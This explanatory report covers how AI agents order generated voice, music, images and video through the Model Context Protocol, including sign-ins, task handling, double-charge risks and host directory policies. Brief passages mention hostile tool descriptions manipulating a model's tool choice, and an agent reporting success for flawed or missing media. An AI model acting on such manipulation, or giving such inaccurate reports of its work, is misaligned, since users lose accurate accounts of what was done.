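# How AI agents call voice, music, image and video generators through shared tool protocols: access, permissions and audit

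## What is a tool-connection protocol?

A tool-connection protocol is a shared set of rules that AI applications use to look up what an outside service can do and send it requests. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released in November 2024. MCP's maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, one kind of socket that accepts many devices.

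MCP carries many kinds of requests, from database queries to commands for robots. A user can type ordinary sentences in a chat window, and a general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can use MCP to obtain narration, a song, a picture or a video clip from a company that specialises in generating it. *Two Years of MCP Builders*, a history of the protocol by Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), also mentions connections to the music program Ableton Live, the 3D program Blender and the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio.

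### The parts of a connection

Suppose the owner of a small coffee roastery wants a 30-second advertisement. The owner asks an assistant for a spoken script, background music, some pictures and a few seconds of video, all saved in the company's online file store. Each step uses standard features of MCP.

The application the owner opened is the host. The AI model inside it acts as an agent when it chooses and carries out a series of actions toward the owner's goal. Four outside services will take part: one for voice, one for music, one for images and video, and the file store. Each has a server, which in MCP means the program that offers a service's abilities to AI applications, wherever that program runs.

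A server mainly offers tools, though it can also supply reference material and ready-made prompts. A tool is one action, with a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. The voice service might have a text-to-speech tool whose inputs are the text and the voice to read it in. The part of the host that communicates with a server is called a client. The host creates a separate client for each server, so the roastery's assistant runs four.

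The owner sees almost none of this. The assistant's settings show a list of connectors. A connector is a server as it appears to the user once someone has added it to the assistant.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, clients request lists of tools from the servers, and the host merges these lists into one catalogue that the model can read. To add a narrator to a script, for example, the model names the voice tool and fills in its inputs. The host sends the call to the server that provides the tool and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it to choose the next step.

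This gives each service fairly little information. One design principle on the Model Context Protocol architecture page is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full conversation stays with the host. The voice service receives a script and the name of a voice, but not which music will play underneath or where the recording will end up, unless the model includes those details in the inputs.

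The host is also responsible for enforcing consent rules and handling the user's decisions about access. MCP standardises the messages but lets each application decide how to use its model. Two assistants could therefore connect to the same voice service but differ in whether they ask the owner before spending money there.

### Local and hosted servers

A local server runs on the user's computer. The host starts it as a program and exchanges messages with it directly, and it typically serves a single client. A hosted server, which the documentation calls "remote", runs on a company's machines and serves many clients over the internet.

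According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), MCP's designers first pictured a local connection between one application, such as Claude's desktop program, and one process on the same machine, and many early servers ran that way without checking credentials. That was tolerable while only the person at the keyboard could call the server. A hosted server, however, has to work out whose account each request concerns.

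The distinction between local and remote servers can mislead when a tool generates media. A local server for a voice service may generate no audio itself and only send the script to the company's computers, along with a secret that identifies the customer.

### Keys, tokens and scopes

Software usually reaches an online service through its application programming interface (API), a set of commands meant for programs instead of people. The service must identify whom a program is acting for, and the rest of this report uses four terms to describe how this works.

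- An API key is a long-lived secret, usually a string of random characters, that gives whoever holds it access to an account. Anyone who copies the key can use it.
- OAuth is the web standard by which a user lets one application act at another service without sharing a password. Most people have met it as a page asking whether some app may see their calendar.
- An access token is the credential that OAuth issues. The client presents it with each request.
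- A scope is a named permission attached to an access token, such as reading files. A token for reading files should fail if the agent tries to delete one.

MCP lets hosted servers accept API keys as well as tokens, though its documentation recommends using OAuth to obtain tokens.

### Why share a protocol at all

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), criticized the need for a custom implementation for every new data source. Without a common standard, connecting each of 5 assistants to each of 8 media services requires developers to build and maintain 5 × 8 = 40 separate integrations. With a shared protocol, each assistant needs one client implementation and each service needs one server, which makes 5 + 8 = 13 implementations.

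The gap widens as the market grows. A ninth media service would require five more integrations without the protocol, but only one more server with it. The protocol reduces the number of pieces to build only when there are several assistants and several services. With two of each, the count is four either way, and a company connecting one assistant to eight services would need eight integrations without the protocol and nine implementations with it.

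Thirteen is also a somewhat optimistic number, because it assumes that everyone implements the standard the same way. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of November 2026 acknowledges that one part of the tool-calling rules, which lets a server return a result in two forms at once, confused developers and led them to implement it differently. Developers who want their service to work well in five assistants may still have to test it in all five.

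Forty pairings of assistant and service are still possible, and in each one a user may grant some authority to an agent. The protocol makes these pairings easy to set up, as intended, so one person can easily have a dozen open at once.

### From one company's project to a shared standard

Earlier attempts included the plug-ins OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in 2023, but a connection built for them worked only with OpenAI's products. In the summer of 2024, David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed an open protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and the two spent the following months building it. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other business software.

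A standard saves little work if only its inventor supports it, so adoption by competitors was the decisive step for MCP. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, first in its toolkit for building agents and later in ChatGPT's desktop app, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google followed in April. Neowin quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling MCP "a good protocol" and promising support in the Gemini models.

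In December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. The fund's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

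No single company owns the standard any longer, though large technology companies still direct much of its development. The maintainers who appeared at a public discussion in April 2026 came from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Maintainer Roundtable*, 2026). The membership list published at the foundation's launch (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) includes about fifty companies, most of them in cloud computing, business software and security, and none that specialises in generated voices, music or video. Such firms can still propose changes, since the process is open to anyone.

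The largest revision so far, on 28 July 2026, made the protocol stateless, meaning each request now carries everything a server needs to answer it. A busy service can therefore spread requests over many machines. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the maintainers also promised to keep any feature working for at least twelve months after marking it for removal. They plan the next release for 30 March 2027.

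Use of the protocol has grown very quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put downloads of its software kits at more than 700 million in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Automated systems download the kits repeatedly, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of people involved. Tool calls are a closer measure of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. It does not state the January number, and the ratio covers tools of every kind, with no separate figure for media.

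### Other ways to connect an agent

An agent can also reach a voice generator without MCP, through direct API calls or command-line tools. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) describes both as common choices among development teams.

With direct API calls, a developer writes code for one service, using its published commands. This gives the developer full control and access to everything the API offers, including features that the service left out of its MCP server. But each application again needs separate code for each service, since code written for one voice company will not work with the next.

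A command-line tool is a program that a person or an agent operates by typing text commands. Many such tools already exist, they need no setup, and models have seen many examples of the popular ones in training. They also leave more room in the model's context window, the text it can consider at one time. A host that uses MCP normally fills some of that space with descriptions of the available tools, which is wasteful if the agent seldom needs most of them.

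The drawback of the command line is that an agent generally inherits all the permissions of the logged-in person's computer account. In *Lesson 16*, the software engineer Addy Osmani finds that acceptable for an agent with a single user, but recommends MCP where many users need separate sign-ins and limited permissions, or where a company must keep an audit record. By that test, the roastery's owner, who works alone, could use either, but an advertising agency with thirty clients would need MCP.

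By spring 2026, some developers were arguing that command-line agents had made MCP less relevant, and MCP's maintainers addressed the claim in their April discussion. Tool calls have grown since then, so it seems unlikely that the protocol is fading. That growth doesn't show which method suits a given job, and Osmani notes that most working systems use both MCP and the command line.

Tool-connection protocols differ from agent-to-agent protocols, the best known of which is Agent2Agent (A2A). Google created A2A, and the Linux Foundation counts more than 150 organisations that support it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. The delegating agent receives a description of the other agent, a task number and progress reports, but does not see the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

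With MCP, the roastery owner's assistant would pick the voice, order the narration and then order the music. With A2A, it might instead hand the whole brief to a production studio's agent and wait for a finished film. The studio's agent would probably call MCP servers itself, but the owner's assistant could not see those calls. The two protocols are complementary. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that in August 2026 A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

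### What media generation adds

Any software that acts on someone's behalf raises the questions of who may call a service, what exactly the account holder permitted, and who can check afterwards. These questions are more pressing when the software requests media, because a generation can cost money or imitate a real person, and the resulting file can reach strangers without the conversation that produced it.

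The roastery's owner signs in to the voice service once. Weeks later, an agent may place an order there while the owner is asleep, or pass part of the job to a second agent. MCP's access rules were not written for either case. The maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that authorization still assumes "a person with a browser at consent time", and that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived credentials that renew an agent's access without asking the user again.

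A permission can be vague even when no one disputes it. A scope that lets an agent generate speech may not specify which voice the agent can use, for which advertisement, or how many paid attempts it can make before choosing one. If the voice is a copy of a living actor's, the owner may have had no right to grant the permission.

Suppose the actor hears the advertisement and complains. The voice and music services may each have a log of their own requests, and the file store has the finished film. Because the servers are isolated from one another, none of them has a record of the order of events. The whole sequence passed only through the host, which belongs to a different company from any of the services.

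## What happens when an agent orders a voice track, a song, an image or a video?

The roastery's 30-second advertisement needs four pieces: a narration, a music track, a picture of a bag of coffee, and an 8-second clip of coffee pouring into a cup. The picture stays on screen for the other 22 seconds. The owner joins the pieces in an editing program. All figures about the roastery, including the prices and waiting times below, are invented.

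| Piece | Service | Price per attempt | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narration, 25 seconds | Voice | $0.40 | 5 seconds |
| Music, 30 seconds | Music | $0.50 | 40 seconds |
| Product picture | Image and video | $0.10 | 15 seconds |
| Clip, 8 seconds | Image and video | $4.00 | 4 minutes |

The advertisement costs $5.00 if the owner accepts every first attempt, and $13.00 if the owner rejects two clips before accepting a third.

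### From the tool list to the finished narration

The narration is the simplest order. The client first sends the voice service's server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, description and input schema, a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, allows a server to leave out tools that the user's permissions do not cover. An agent permitted only to generate speech might never learn that the service can also copy voices. The reply includes a time limit for reusing the list, so the client doesn't have to fetch it before every call.

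The model chooses a tool by comparing the descriptions with the owner's request. It has little information besides the service's own wording, so a vague description can lead it to the wrong tool, and a hostile one can manipulate it. The standard tool definition has no price field, so a service that wants the agent to weigh costs has to mention them in the description or offer another way to look them up.

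Before the client sends the call, the host can show the owner the script and the chosen voice, and wait for approval. The specification recommends this step but does not require it. In Claude, users can set each tool to run automatically or to ask first, according to *Hosted MCP server*, a guide from the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. If a tool is set to run automatically, the agent can spend the owner's money without further approval.

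The client then sends the order in JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a label:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "text_to_speech",
    "arguments": {
      "text": "Roasted on Monday. In your cup by Friday.",
      "voice": "warm-alto"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
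        "name": "RoasteryAssistant",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of JSON-RPC, the general message format that MCP builds on. The client chooses the `id` to match the reply to the request. `method` is the kind of request, and `params` holds its details. Within `params`, `name` identifies the tool and `arguments` contains the inputs, which this voice service defines as `text` and `voice`.

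The `_meta` field describes the software making the request. `protocolVersion` is the version of MCP it uses, `clientInfo` holds its `name` and `version`, and `clientCapabilities` lists the optional features it supports (none in this case). The access token from the owner's sign-in travels separately, in the web request's header. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the header also repeats the method and the tool's name so that network equipment can route calls without opening the message.

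The voice service checks the token, runs its speech model and charges the account $0.40. Its server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "resource_link",
        "uri": "https://voice.example/files/n7.wav",
        "name": "narration.wav",
        "mimeType": "audio/wav"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
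  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` and `id` values match those in the request, and `result` holds the answer. A `resultType` of `complete` means the call is over. `content` lists what the tool produced, in this case one item. Its `type` shows that it is a link to a file, and `uri`, `name` and `mimeType` give the file's address, name and format. `isError` would be `true` if, for example, the account had run out of credit, and the server would add an explanation that the model could act on. The client passes the result to the model, which can then order the music.

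### Calls without a session

Until July 2026, a client using a hosted server normally had to open a session before it could call a tool. The client sent an `initialize` message, the server returned a session identifier, and every later request carried that identifier. This tied the client to the machine that had issued the identifier, according to the announcement of the draft revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July revision removed this handshake and the session, and moved the information they had carried into `_meta`.

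The drawback is that a server can no longer rely on a session to connect one call with the next, which matters when one piece of media builds on another. Suppose the owner wants the clip to open on the product picture. The image tool can return an identifier such as `img_52`, which the model then passes to the video tool as an ordinary input. MCP's documentation calls this kind of identifier a "handle".

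The maintainers prefer handles to hidden session data because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to another. But models can also get handles wrong. Bansal and Chang (2025), in *Tasks*, describe a team working on Amazon's code-migration tools whose model made up job names if it had not listed the real ones first. A made-up handle should only cause an error, as long as the server checks on every call that the user is allowed to access the item. The specification recommends this check but does not require it.

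Without a session, a server also needs a new way to ask the user a question during a call. It now returns a result of type `input_required` that contains the question. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, told Model Context Protocol that this would let Supabase's tools confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. A video service could ask the roastery's owner to approve $4.00 in the same way.

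Assistants and services adopt the new version at different times. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out across its products. A client that supports both versions can try the new form of request first and fall back to the handshake if the server does not recognise it.

### Files the assistant may never see or hear

The specification defines five types of content that a tool can return: text, images, audio, links to resources and embedded resources. A resource here is a file or other piece of data with its own address. A tool can also return structured data, such as a table of prices, in a separate field.

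There is no type for video. The clip therefore has to come back as a link or as an embedded resource, with a `mimeType` such as `video/mp4` to identify the format. (A server could also put a web address in a text reply, but the host would then have to recognise it as a video.)

Links suit large files better. To place a media file inside a JSON message, the server has to convert it to base64, an encoding that turns every 3 bytes into 4 characters of text. If the roastery's clip is 24 megabytes, the encoded version is 32. The host then has to keep that text out of the model's context, where it would leave no room for anything else.

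ElevenLabs' hosted server returns speech as a short-lived download link. According to the company's instructions, its local server normally saves the file on the user's computer and returns the file's location, though the user can choose to receive the data in base64 instead, or both.

If the voice service returns a short-lived link, the agent has to save the narration before the link expires. MCP does not connect the voice service directly to the file store. The agent can give the link to the file store's upload tool, if that tool accepts web addresses, or the host can download the file and upload it to the store. If the agent waits until the owner returns on Thursday, the link may have expired. Unless the voice service has kept a copy in the owner's account, replacing the narration means paying for a new one, which may not sound the same.

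The model may also be unable to check what it ordered. A link provides only the file's name, format and address, so the host has to fetch the file and the model has to be able to process that kind of media. An earlier edition of the specification notes that providers differ in the image types they support (Model Context Protocol). An agent could order a narration that mispronounces the roastery's name, save it and report success, because the reply doesn't show the mistake and `isError` is `false` when the tool has run correctly.

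Someone therefore has to listen, and MCP Apps can make that easier. It is an extension, an optional addition to the protocol that hosts and servers can adopt separately. It lets a server supply a small interactive web page for the host to display inside the conversation. The voice service could show a player with three readings of the script and a button under each. The host runs the page in a sandbox, which prevents the page from reaching the rest of the application.

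Such a page could include a "make another" button that could cost $0.40 per press. According to Model Context Protocol, an action that starts on the page goes through the same consent and audit steps as a direct tool call. The host decides how strict those steps are. Jaiswal explains that if a host does not support MCP Apps, the server can return plain text or data instead. The roastery's owner might therefore get a player in one assistant and only a link in another.

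### Jobs that take minutes

The narration takes five seconds, so the client can wait for it. But the clip takes four minutes, and many clients and much of the network equipment between client and server time out long before that. The Agentic AI Foundation lists video conversion and audio transcription among the jobs with this problem.

Developers used to get around this problem by splitting one tool into three, for starting the job, checking its status and collecting the result. The model had to check the status itself, and Bansal and Chang found that this was unreliable. In one research product, the agent sometimes checked once, said it was waiting and ended its turn, so it could not continue until the user wrote another message.

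MCP has an extension called Tasks for jobs such as generating a video clip. An experimental version appeared in the core protocol in November 2025, and *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) redesigned it for the July revision. When the agent orders a clip, the video server can reply immediately with a `resultType` of `task`. The reply includes an identifier for the job, its status, a suggested interval between checks and the time after which the server may delete the job.

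If the suggested interval is five seconds, the client checks the four-minute job about 48 times. The client's software can do this without involving the model until the clip is ready. The final check returns whatever an ordinary call would have returned, such as a link to the video. If the owner's laptop loses its connection in the second minute, a client that has saved the job's identifier can reconnect and use it to continue.

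If the video service rejects the prompt and its tool returns an error, the job's status is still `completed`, and the rejection appears inside the result. Chang and McCaffrey reserve `failed` for errors in the protocol exchange itself. An assistant that checks only the status could therefore tell the user that a clip is ready when none exists.

If the owner notices after one minute that the prompt describes tea, the client can send a cancellation, but the server only has to acknowledge it and may finish the clip anyway. The rules on cancellation do not cover who pays for that clip.

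Tasks also works only if both the client and the server support it, and Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* notes that support varies between hosts. The client in the narration example declared no optional features, so the server could not have given it a task. With such a client, the video service would have to hold the connection open, offer the older set of three tools or return an error.

### Paying twice for one clip

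If the client orders the clip and the connection fails before any reply arrives, the client cannot tell what happened. The order may never have reached the video service, or the service may have made the clip, charged $4.00 and sent a reply that got lost.

Earlier versions of MCP partly solved this by letting a client reconnect to an interrupted stream and collect the messages it had missed. The July revision removed that feature. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken stream now loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again with a new `id`. That looks like a second order to the server. If the service fills both, the owner pays $8.00 for the clip and $9.00 for the advertisement. The owner would receive only the second clip, which would probably differ from the first because video generators seldom produce the same result twice.

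When a response stream closes, the server must treat the request as cancelled and should stop work as soon as is practical. This rule reduces the risk, because a service that charges only for finished clips might then charge only once. It doesn't help if the clip was already finished when the connection broke, or if the service charges at the start.

A lost reply is an ordinary fault. ElevenLabs warns developers that slow operations, such as designing a new voice, can cause timeout errors in a testing program even though the tool has done its work. It says this should not happen in a client like Claude. A developer who assumed the tool had failed and ran it again would probably use credits twice.

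Tasks shortens the period in which a failure can lose the clip from the full four minutes to the time the client needs to receive and save the job's identifier, which might be less than a second. The clip can still be lost in that time because the server creates both the job and its identifier before it replies. If that first reply gets lost, the job keeps running, but the client has no identifier to look it up with.

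Chang and McCaffrey's redesign also removed the command that listed a user's jobs, which might have helped the client find the missing job. They removed it because, without sessions, some servers cannot reliably tell which jobs belong to which user, and a list could expose one customer's work to another. Under Bansal and Chang's original proposal, the client chose the identifier itself, so it could have asked about the job even if it had never received a reply.

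When a second order arrives with the same inputs, the server needs some way to tell whether it is a repeated message or another purchase. It can't just ignore the order, because people doing creative work often want more than one result from the same inputs. For example, the owner may send the same prompt twice to get two clips to choose from.

Payment systems commonly solve this with an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. The client creates a unique key for each purchase and sends it with the first attempt and every retry. If the server has already completed an order with that key, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the work. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes this method for web services in general.

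MCP has no such key. The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warned that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and that developers may overlook it. The protocol was revised in July, but the official list of changes does not include a key. In March, the developer MarlzRana had tried to add one in the draft *wip* (2026), but a reviewer closed it the same day because the specification had no such field. The maintainers had left the idea for a later proposal, and the reviewer found that nobody had filed one yet.

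Tools can carry a label, `idempotentHint`, that marks repeated calls as harmless (Model Context Protocol). Clients must not trust this label unless they trust the server that supplies it, and it does not prevent a second charge. In slides for an MCP developer conference, Munjal argues that idempotency is "enforced server-side — or it doesn’t exist", and recommends that every tool with lasting effects require an idempotency key as an input.

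MCP does not prevent double charges, but a media service can do so today by adding a key to its own tool. This protection can fail because the model normally fills in a tool's inputs, including the key. If the client resends a lost request unchanged, the key stays the same and the owner pays once. But if the model gets a timeout error and writes a new call, it may also write a new key, and the server will then accept the call as a new purchase.

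A service can avoid relying on the model's memory by splitting the purchase between two tools. One creates a free draft order and returns a handle, and the other generates the clip for that handle, at most once. A lost reply from the first tool leaves only an empty draft. If the reply from the second is lost, the agent can call it again with the same handle and receive the clip the owner has already paid for. A second clip would need a new draft, which the host could show to the owner before they pay.

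## How does one media service reach assistants from different companies?

A media company can use one hosted server to serve customers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini at the same web address. It has less control over how those customers find the connector, because each host company sets its own rules, and the rules for media generators differ considerably.

### One address, several assistants

Suno, which generates songs from written descriptions, publishes a single server address. Its setup page shows where to enter the address in Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. In Claude, the user opens the connector settings, pastes the address and signs in to Suno. ChatGPT has a similar form. In Cursor, the user pastes a few lines into a settings file. None of them requires an API key.

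All of these are custom connectors: the user adds the service by pasting its address instead of finding it in a directory, which is a host company's reviewed list of connectors.

Songs ordered through different assistants use credits from the same Suno plan and go into the same Suno library. If the roastery's owner orders a track through Claude on Monday and opens ChatGPT on Tuesday, ChatGPT can find the track and request a slower version from Suno. But ChatGPT can't see the Claude conversation, so the owner would have to explain again that they turned down two earlier tracks for sounding like a car advertisement.

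### From a pasted key to a sign-in

ElevenLabs took longer to reach this arrangement. It first offered a local server. According to Claude Code Marketplaces' *ElevenLabs*, a copy of the project's instructions, the user created an API key, installed a helper program and pasted the key into the configuration file of Claude's desktop app. Other hosts had their own configuration files, so someone who used three hosts would probably have kept three copies of the key. To cut off one host, the user would have had to replace the key and paste the new one into the other two.

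ElevenLabs no longer maintains that server and directs users to a hosted one. They sign in through OAuth without installing anything and can revoke the connection. A hosted server can also work with assistants in a web browser, which can't normally start a program on the user's computer.

In September 2026 the hosted server gained a much wider range of tools. It now gives access to more than 50 models, according to gen-ai.news' *ElevenLabs MCP can now generate voice, music, images & video* (2026). The roastery's owner could order the narration, music, picture and clip from this one company, with one sign-in instead of three. This is convenient, but it also means that a single connection is authorized to do more.

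Besides its general address, ElevenLabs has separate addresses for its isolated environments in the European Union, India and Singapore, which serve customers whose data has to stay in a region. Each environment also has its own accounts. An employee who pastes the general address by mistake won't reach their company's regional workspace.

Higgsfield, an image and video company, follows the same pattern. It advertises "35+ models and tools" through one server, again without an API key. That figure counts models and tools together, so it can't be compared directly with ElevenLabs' 50 models.

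### What changes from one host to the next

The table shows the setup instructions that Suno and ElevenLabs give for four assistants.

| Assistant | Suno | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Paste the address | Paste the address for the full version, or add a restricted one from the directory |
| ChatGPT | Paste the address | Install from the directory |
| Cursor | Paste the address into a settings file | Install from the directory |
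| Gemini | Paste the address | No specific instructions |

ElevenLabs describes a one-click installation for ChatGPT and Cursor, followed by a sign-in. This saves perhaps a minute compared with pasting an address. To look for an address, a user must already know that the service exists, whereas someone browsing a directory for help with an advertisement might come across ElevenLabs by chance.

Access also depends on the user's subscription to the assistant. Suno warns that some assistants allow custom connectors only on certain paid plans. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* announced support for custom MCP servers in Spark, the Gemini agent that carries out tasks for the user. But as of August 2026, according to a setup guide from the sales-data company ZoomInfo, the feature required a personal Google account, a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription and an activity-saving setting left on. It was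 available only to adults in the United States, and only in English. Instructions from the restaurant-software company MarginEdge listed the same two subscriptions.

Under those conditions, a roastery owner in Lisbon could not have added Suno to Gemini. An owner in Chicago could have, but would have paid Google for the subscription and Suno for the songs. If the roastery used Google's business accounts, the owner would also have needed a personal account.

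In Claude, a workspace administrator can also disable any of the ElevenLabs connector's tools for the whole organisation, and employees can't switch them back on. Two people with the same ElevenLabs plan may therefore differ in whether they can generate a video through their assistant.

### What Anthropic's directory leaves out

A directory lets the host company decide which software to show its users. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy excludes software that "uses AI models to generate images, video, or audio content". It also excludes software that transfers money or serves advertisements.

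The policy allows two exceptions to the exclusion. Anthropic can give written permission for software that would otherwise be unacceptable. Design software that uses AI to make visual aids such as slides, charts and logos may also generate images as part of a design workflow, as long as its developer does not offer standalone image generation as a primary service.

ElevenLabs offers two versions of its product. The one in Claude's directory leaves out image, video and music generation. Users who want those tools can add the full server as a custom connector.

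The directory version keeps the full server's tools for managing voice agents (automated assistants that talk to a company's customers), and ElevenLabs' list of those tools includes turning text into speech. Speech is audio content, so a literal reading of the policy would exclude that tool. Anthropic may have given permission, or it may regard speech as a natural part of managing a voice agent. The policy doesn't name the companies that have received permission.

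Adobe's connector is easier to reconcile with the rules because the exclusion doesn't cover editing, such as cropping a photograph or trimming a clip. MacRumors' *Claude Gains Integrations With Adobe, Blender, SketchUp and Other Creative Apps* reported in April 2026 that the connector offered more than 50 tools from Photoshop, Premiere and other Adobe programs. Some other connectors in the same announcement don't generate media either. The Ableton connector answers questions about the company's music software, and the Splice connector searches a catalogue of existing samples.

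The design exception probably covers those of Adobe's tools that create images with AI. Adobe also sells an image generator, Firefly, but few people would call that its primary service. The test therefore depends partly on what else a company sells. A tool that generates a picture of a coffee bag from a sentence could be acceptable from Adobe, as one step in a design job, but unacceptable from a company that mainly sells generated pictures.

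Synthesia, which makes videos of AI-generated presenters reading a script, is a harder case. On 18 November 2026 it announced that its video agent was available in Claude. A user can describe a video in the chat or give the agent a document, slide deck or spreadsheet to work from. Video generation is Synthesia's main business, so the design exception seems a poor fit. A directory listing would probably need Anthropic's written permission, while a custom connector would not. "Available in Claude" would be accurate either way, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that Anthropic has approved a service.

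### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's directory to outside developers on 17 December 2025, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). It now calls the listings plugins. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit many goods and services, from gambling to forged documents, but contain no general ban on media generation. ElevenLabs can therefore offer a one-click connector in the directory.

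The rules also require a plugin to suit users aged 13 to 17, so a video service must keep its output fit for teenagers. A plugin should also offer something that ChatGPT can't already do, which might be a problem for a service that only turns sentences into pictures. Tools should be safe to retry where possible, or indicate that a retry may repeat the effect. For a video service, that would mean warning the model that a second call could lead to a second charge.

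OpenAI also forbids plugins from selling digital goods, including credits. Suppose the roastery's owner rejects two clips and has no credits left for a third. The plugin can explain the problem and link to a page that describes the plans, but it can't link to a checkout. The owner has to go to the video company's website to buy more credits.

Suno has ChatGPT users paste in an address, even though OpenAI has no rule against music generators. Suno may not have sought a listing yet, since its page still has a button for requesting early access.

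Google was slower to set up a common process. Kothari, who runs a workflow-software company that was trying to reach Gemini's users, found no single listing to apply for. Kothari's *How to get your MCP server into Google Gemini* described several unconnected routes. Google negotiated directly with partners such as the design company Canva. Individual users could paste a server's address into Spark, and business customers could connect servers through their own administrators. Google's command-line tool also had a public gallery of extensions, which Google said it did not vet.

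On 28 October 2026, Google announced a platform where developers can build and manage apps for both Gemini and Google Search (Mistry and Lowe, 2026, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place*). It opened as a preview for developers in the United States, and Gemini and Search together had more than 50 integrations at the time (Rao, 2026, *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*).

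Adobe had joined Gemini's connected apps a month earlier, McNeal (2026) reported in *Gemini just got a big upgrade with new connected apps*. Canva is also a connected app, so Google evidently accepts creative software. It is less clear how Google will treat a company whose main product is generated media, and Suno's users still have to paste its address into Gemini.

All three host companies try to stop services from manipulating the model's choice of tool. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Opens Connected Apps Preview For AI Mode & Gemini* that Google's policy bars misleading descriptions meant to get an app picked. OpenAI gives `pick_me` as an example of a tool name to avoid, and Anthropic rejects descriptions that promote products. These rules matter most to someone who has connected two competing music services.

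### Does the exclusion protect anyone?

Anthropic's policy gives no reason for excluding media generators. One plausible reason is that users may take a directory listing as a recommendation, and a generator is hard to vouch for. A reviewer can learn most of what a calendar tool will do for other people by testing it, but testing a voice generator doesn't show whose voice the next customer will ask for. Requiring written permission lets Anthropic consider such services one at a time.

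The exclusion also reduces casual use. Someone who opens the directory to connect a spreadsheet won't come across a tool for making realistic videos of people, because users have to look for that service themselves and paste in its address.

That effort is now very small, however. Higgsfield's website has an "Add to Claude" button that opens the custom-connector form with the name and address already filled in. Other buttons start a new Claude conversation with a prewritten prompt, such as one for a product-review video. The prompt includes Higgsfield's address and an instruction to suggest connecting it if the user hasn't already. A user can get from an advertisement to a working video generator without knowing what a custom connector is. Neither Anthropic's policy nor ElevenLabs' guide gives the number of people who use each route, so the effect on discovery is hard to judge.

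Custom connectors also don't have to pass the directory's review, though Anthropic may examine them in other ways. Under Anthropic's review checklist, a server's domain should match the service it represents, and tool descriptions can't contain hidden instructions. If the roastery's owner copies what looks like Suno's address from a forum post and it leads to an imitation, the imitation could collect whatever the agent sends it, such as lyrics or an unreleased slogan. A directory review might have caught the wrong domain.

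The directory's review can be light, which makes the difference smaller. By default, Anthropic scans a submitted server automatically and lists it with a "Community" label. Only some listings go on to a slower review, in which people test every tool, and earn a "Verified" label. Anthropic chooses these by how useful they seem to Claude's users, so it's possible that no person has tested a Community connector.

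The exclusion makes sense as a decision about what Anthropic is willing to recommend. The safety argument for it is weaker, because people who want a media generator can still get one, but only through the route with fewer checks. Anthropic could use its written permissions to list selected generators if they pass the Verified review. This would give users a checked address without opening the directory to every generator, though it would also make those services easier to find.

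### Signing in to one company and using another's model

A directory listing or a pasted address identifies the company that runs the server, but another company's model may generate the media. Higgsfield's image menu, for example, links to a model labelled `gpt_image_2`, which appears to be OpenAI's. An ElevenLabs account can also use other companies' language models to generate what a voice agent says. ElevenLabs suggests asking what an agent would cost with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of its 50 or more media models probably come from other companies too, since ElevenLabs first became known for speech.

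Suppose the roastery's owner orders the product picture through a reseller of this kind. The owner signs in to the reseller, and the agent's access token works only there. The reseller forwards the prompt to the company that runs the model, normally using its own account and API key. The model company sends the picture back and bills the reseller, which deducts credits from the owner's balance. The model company may know only that the order came from one of the reseller's customers.

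Through a reseller, the owner can use many models with one account and one bill. The agent can try the same prompt on several models without separate sign-ins. If a better model comes out, the reseller can add it without the owner having to set anything up.
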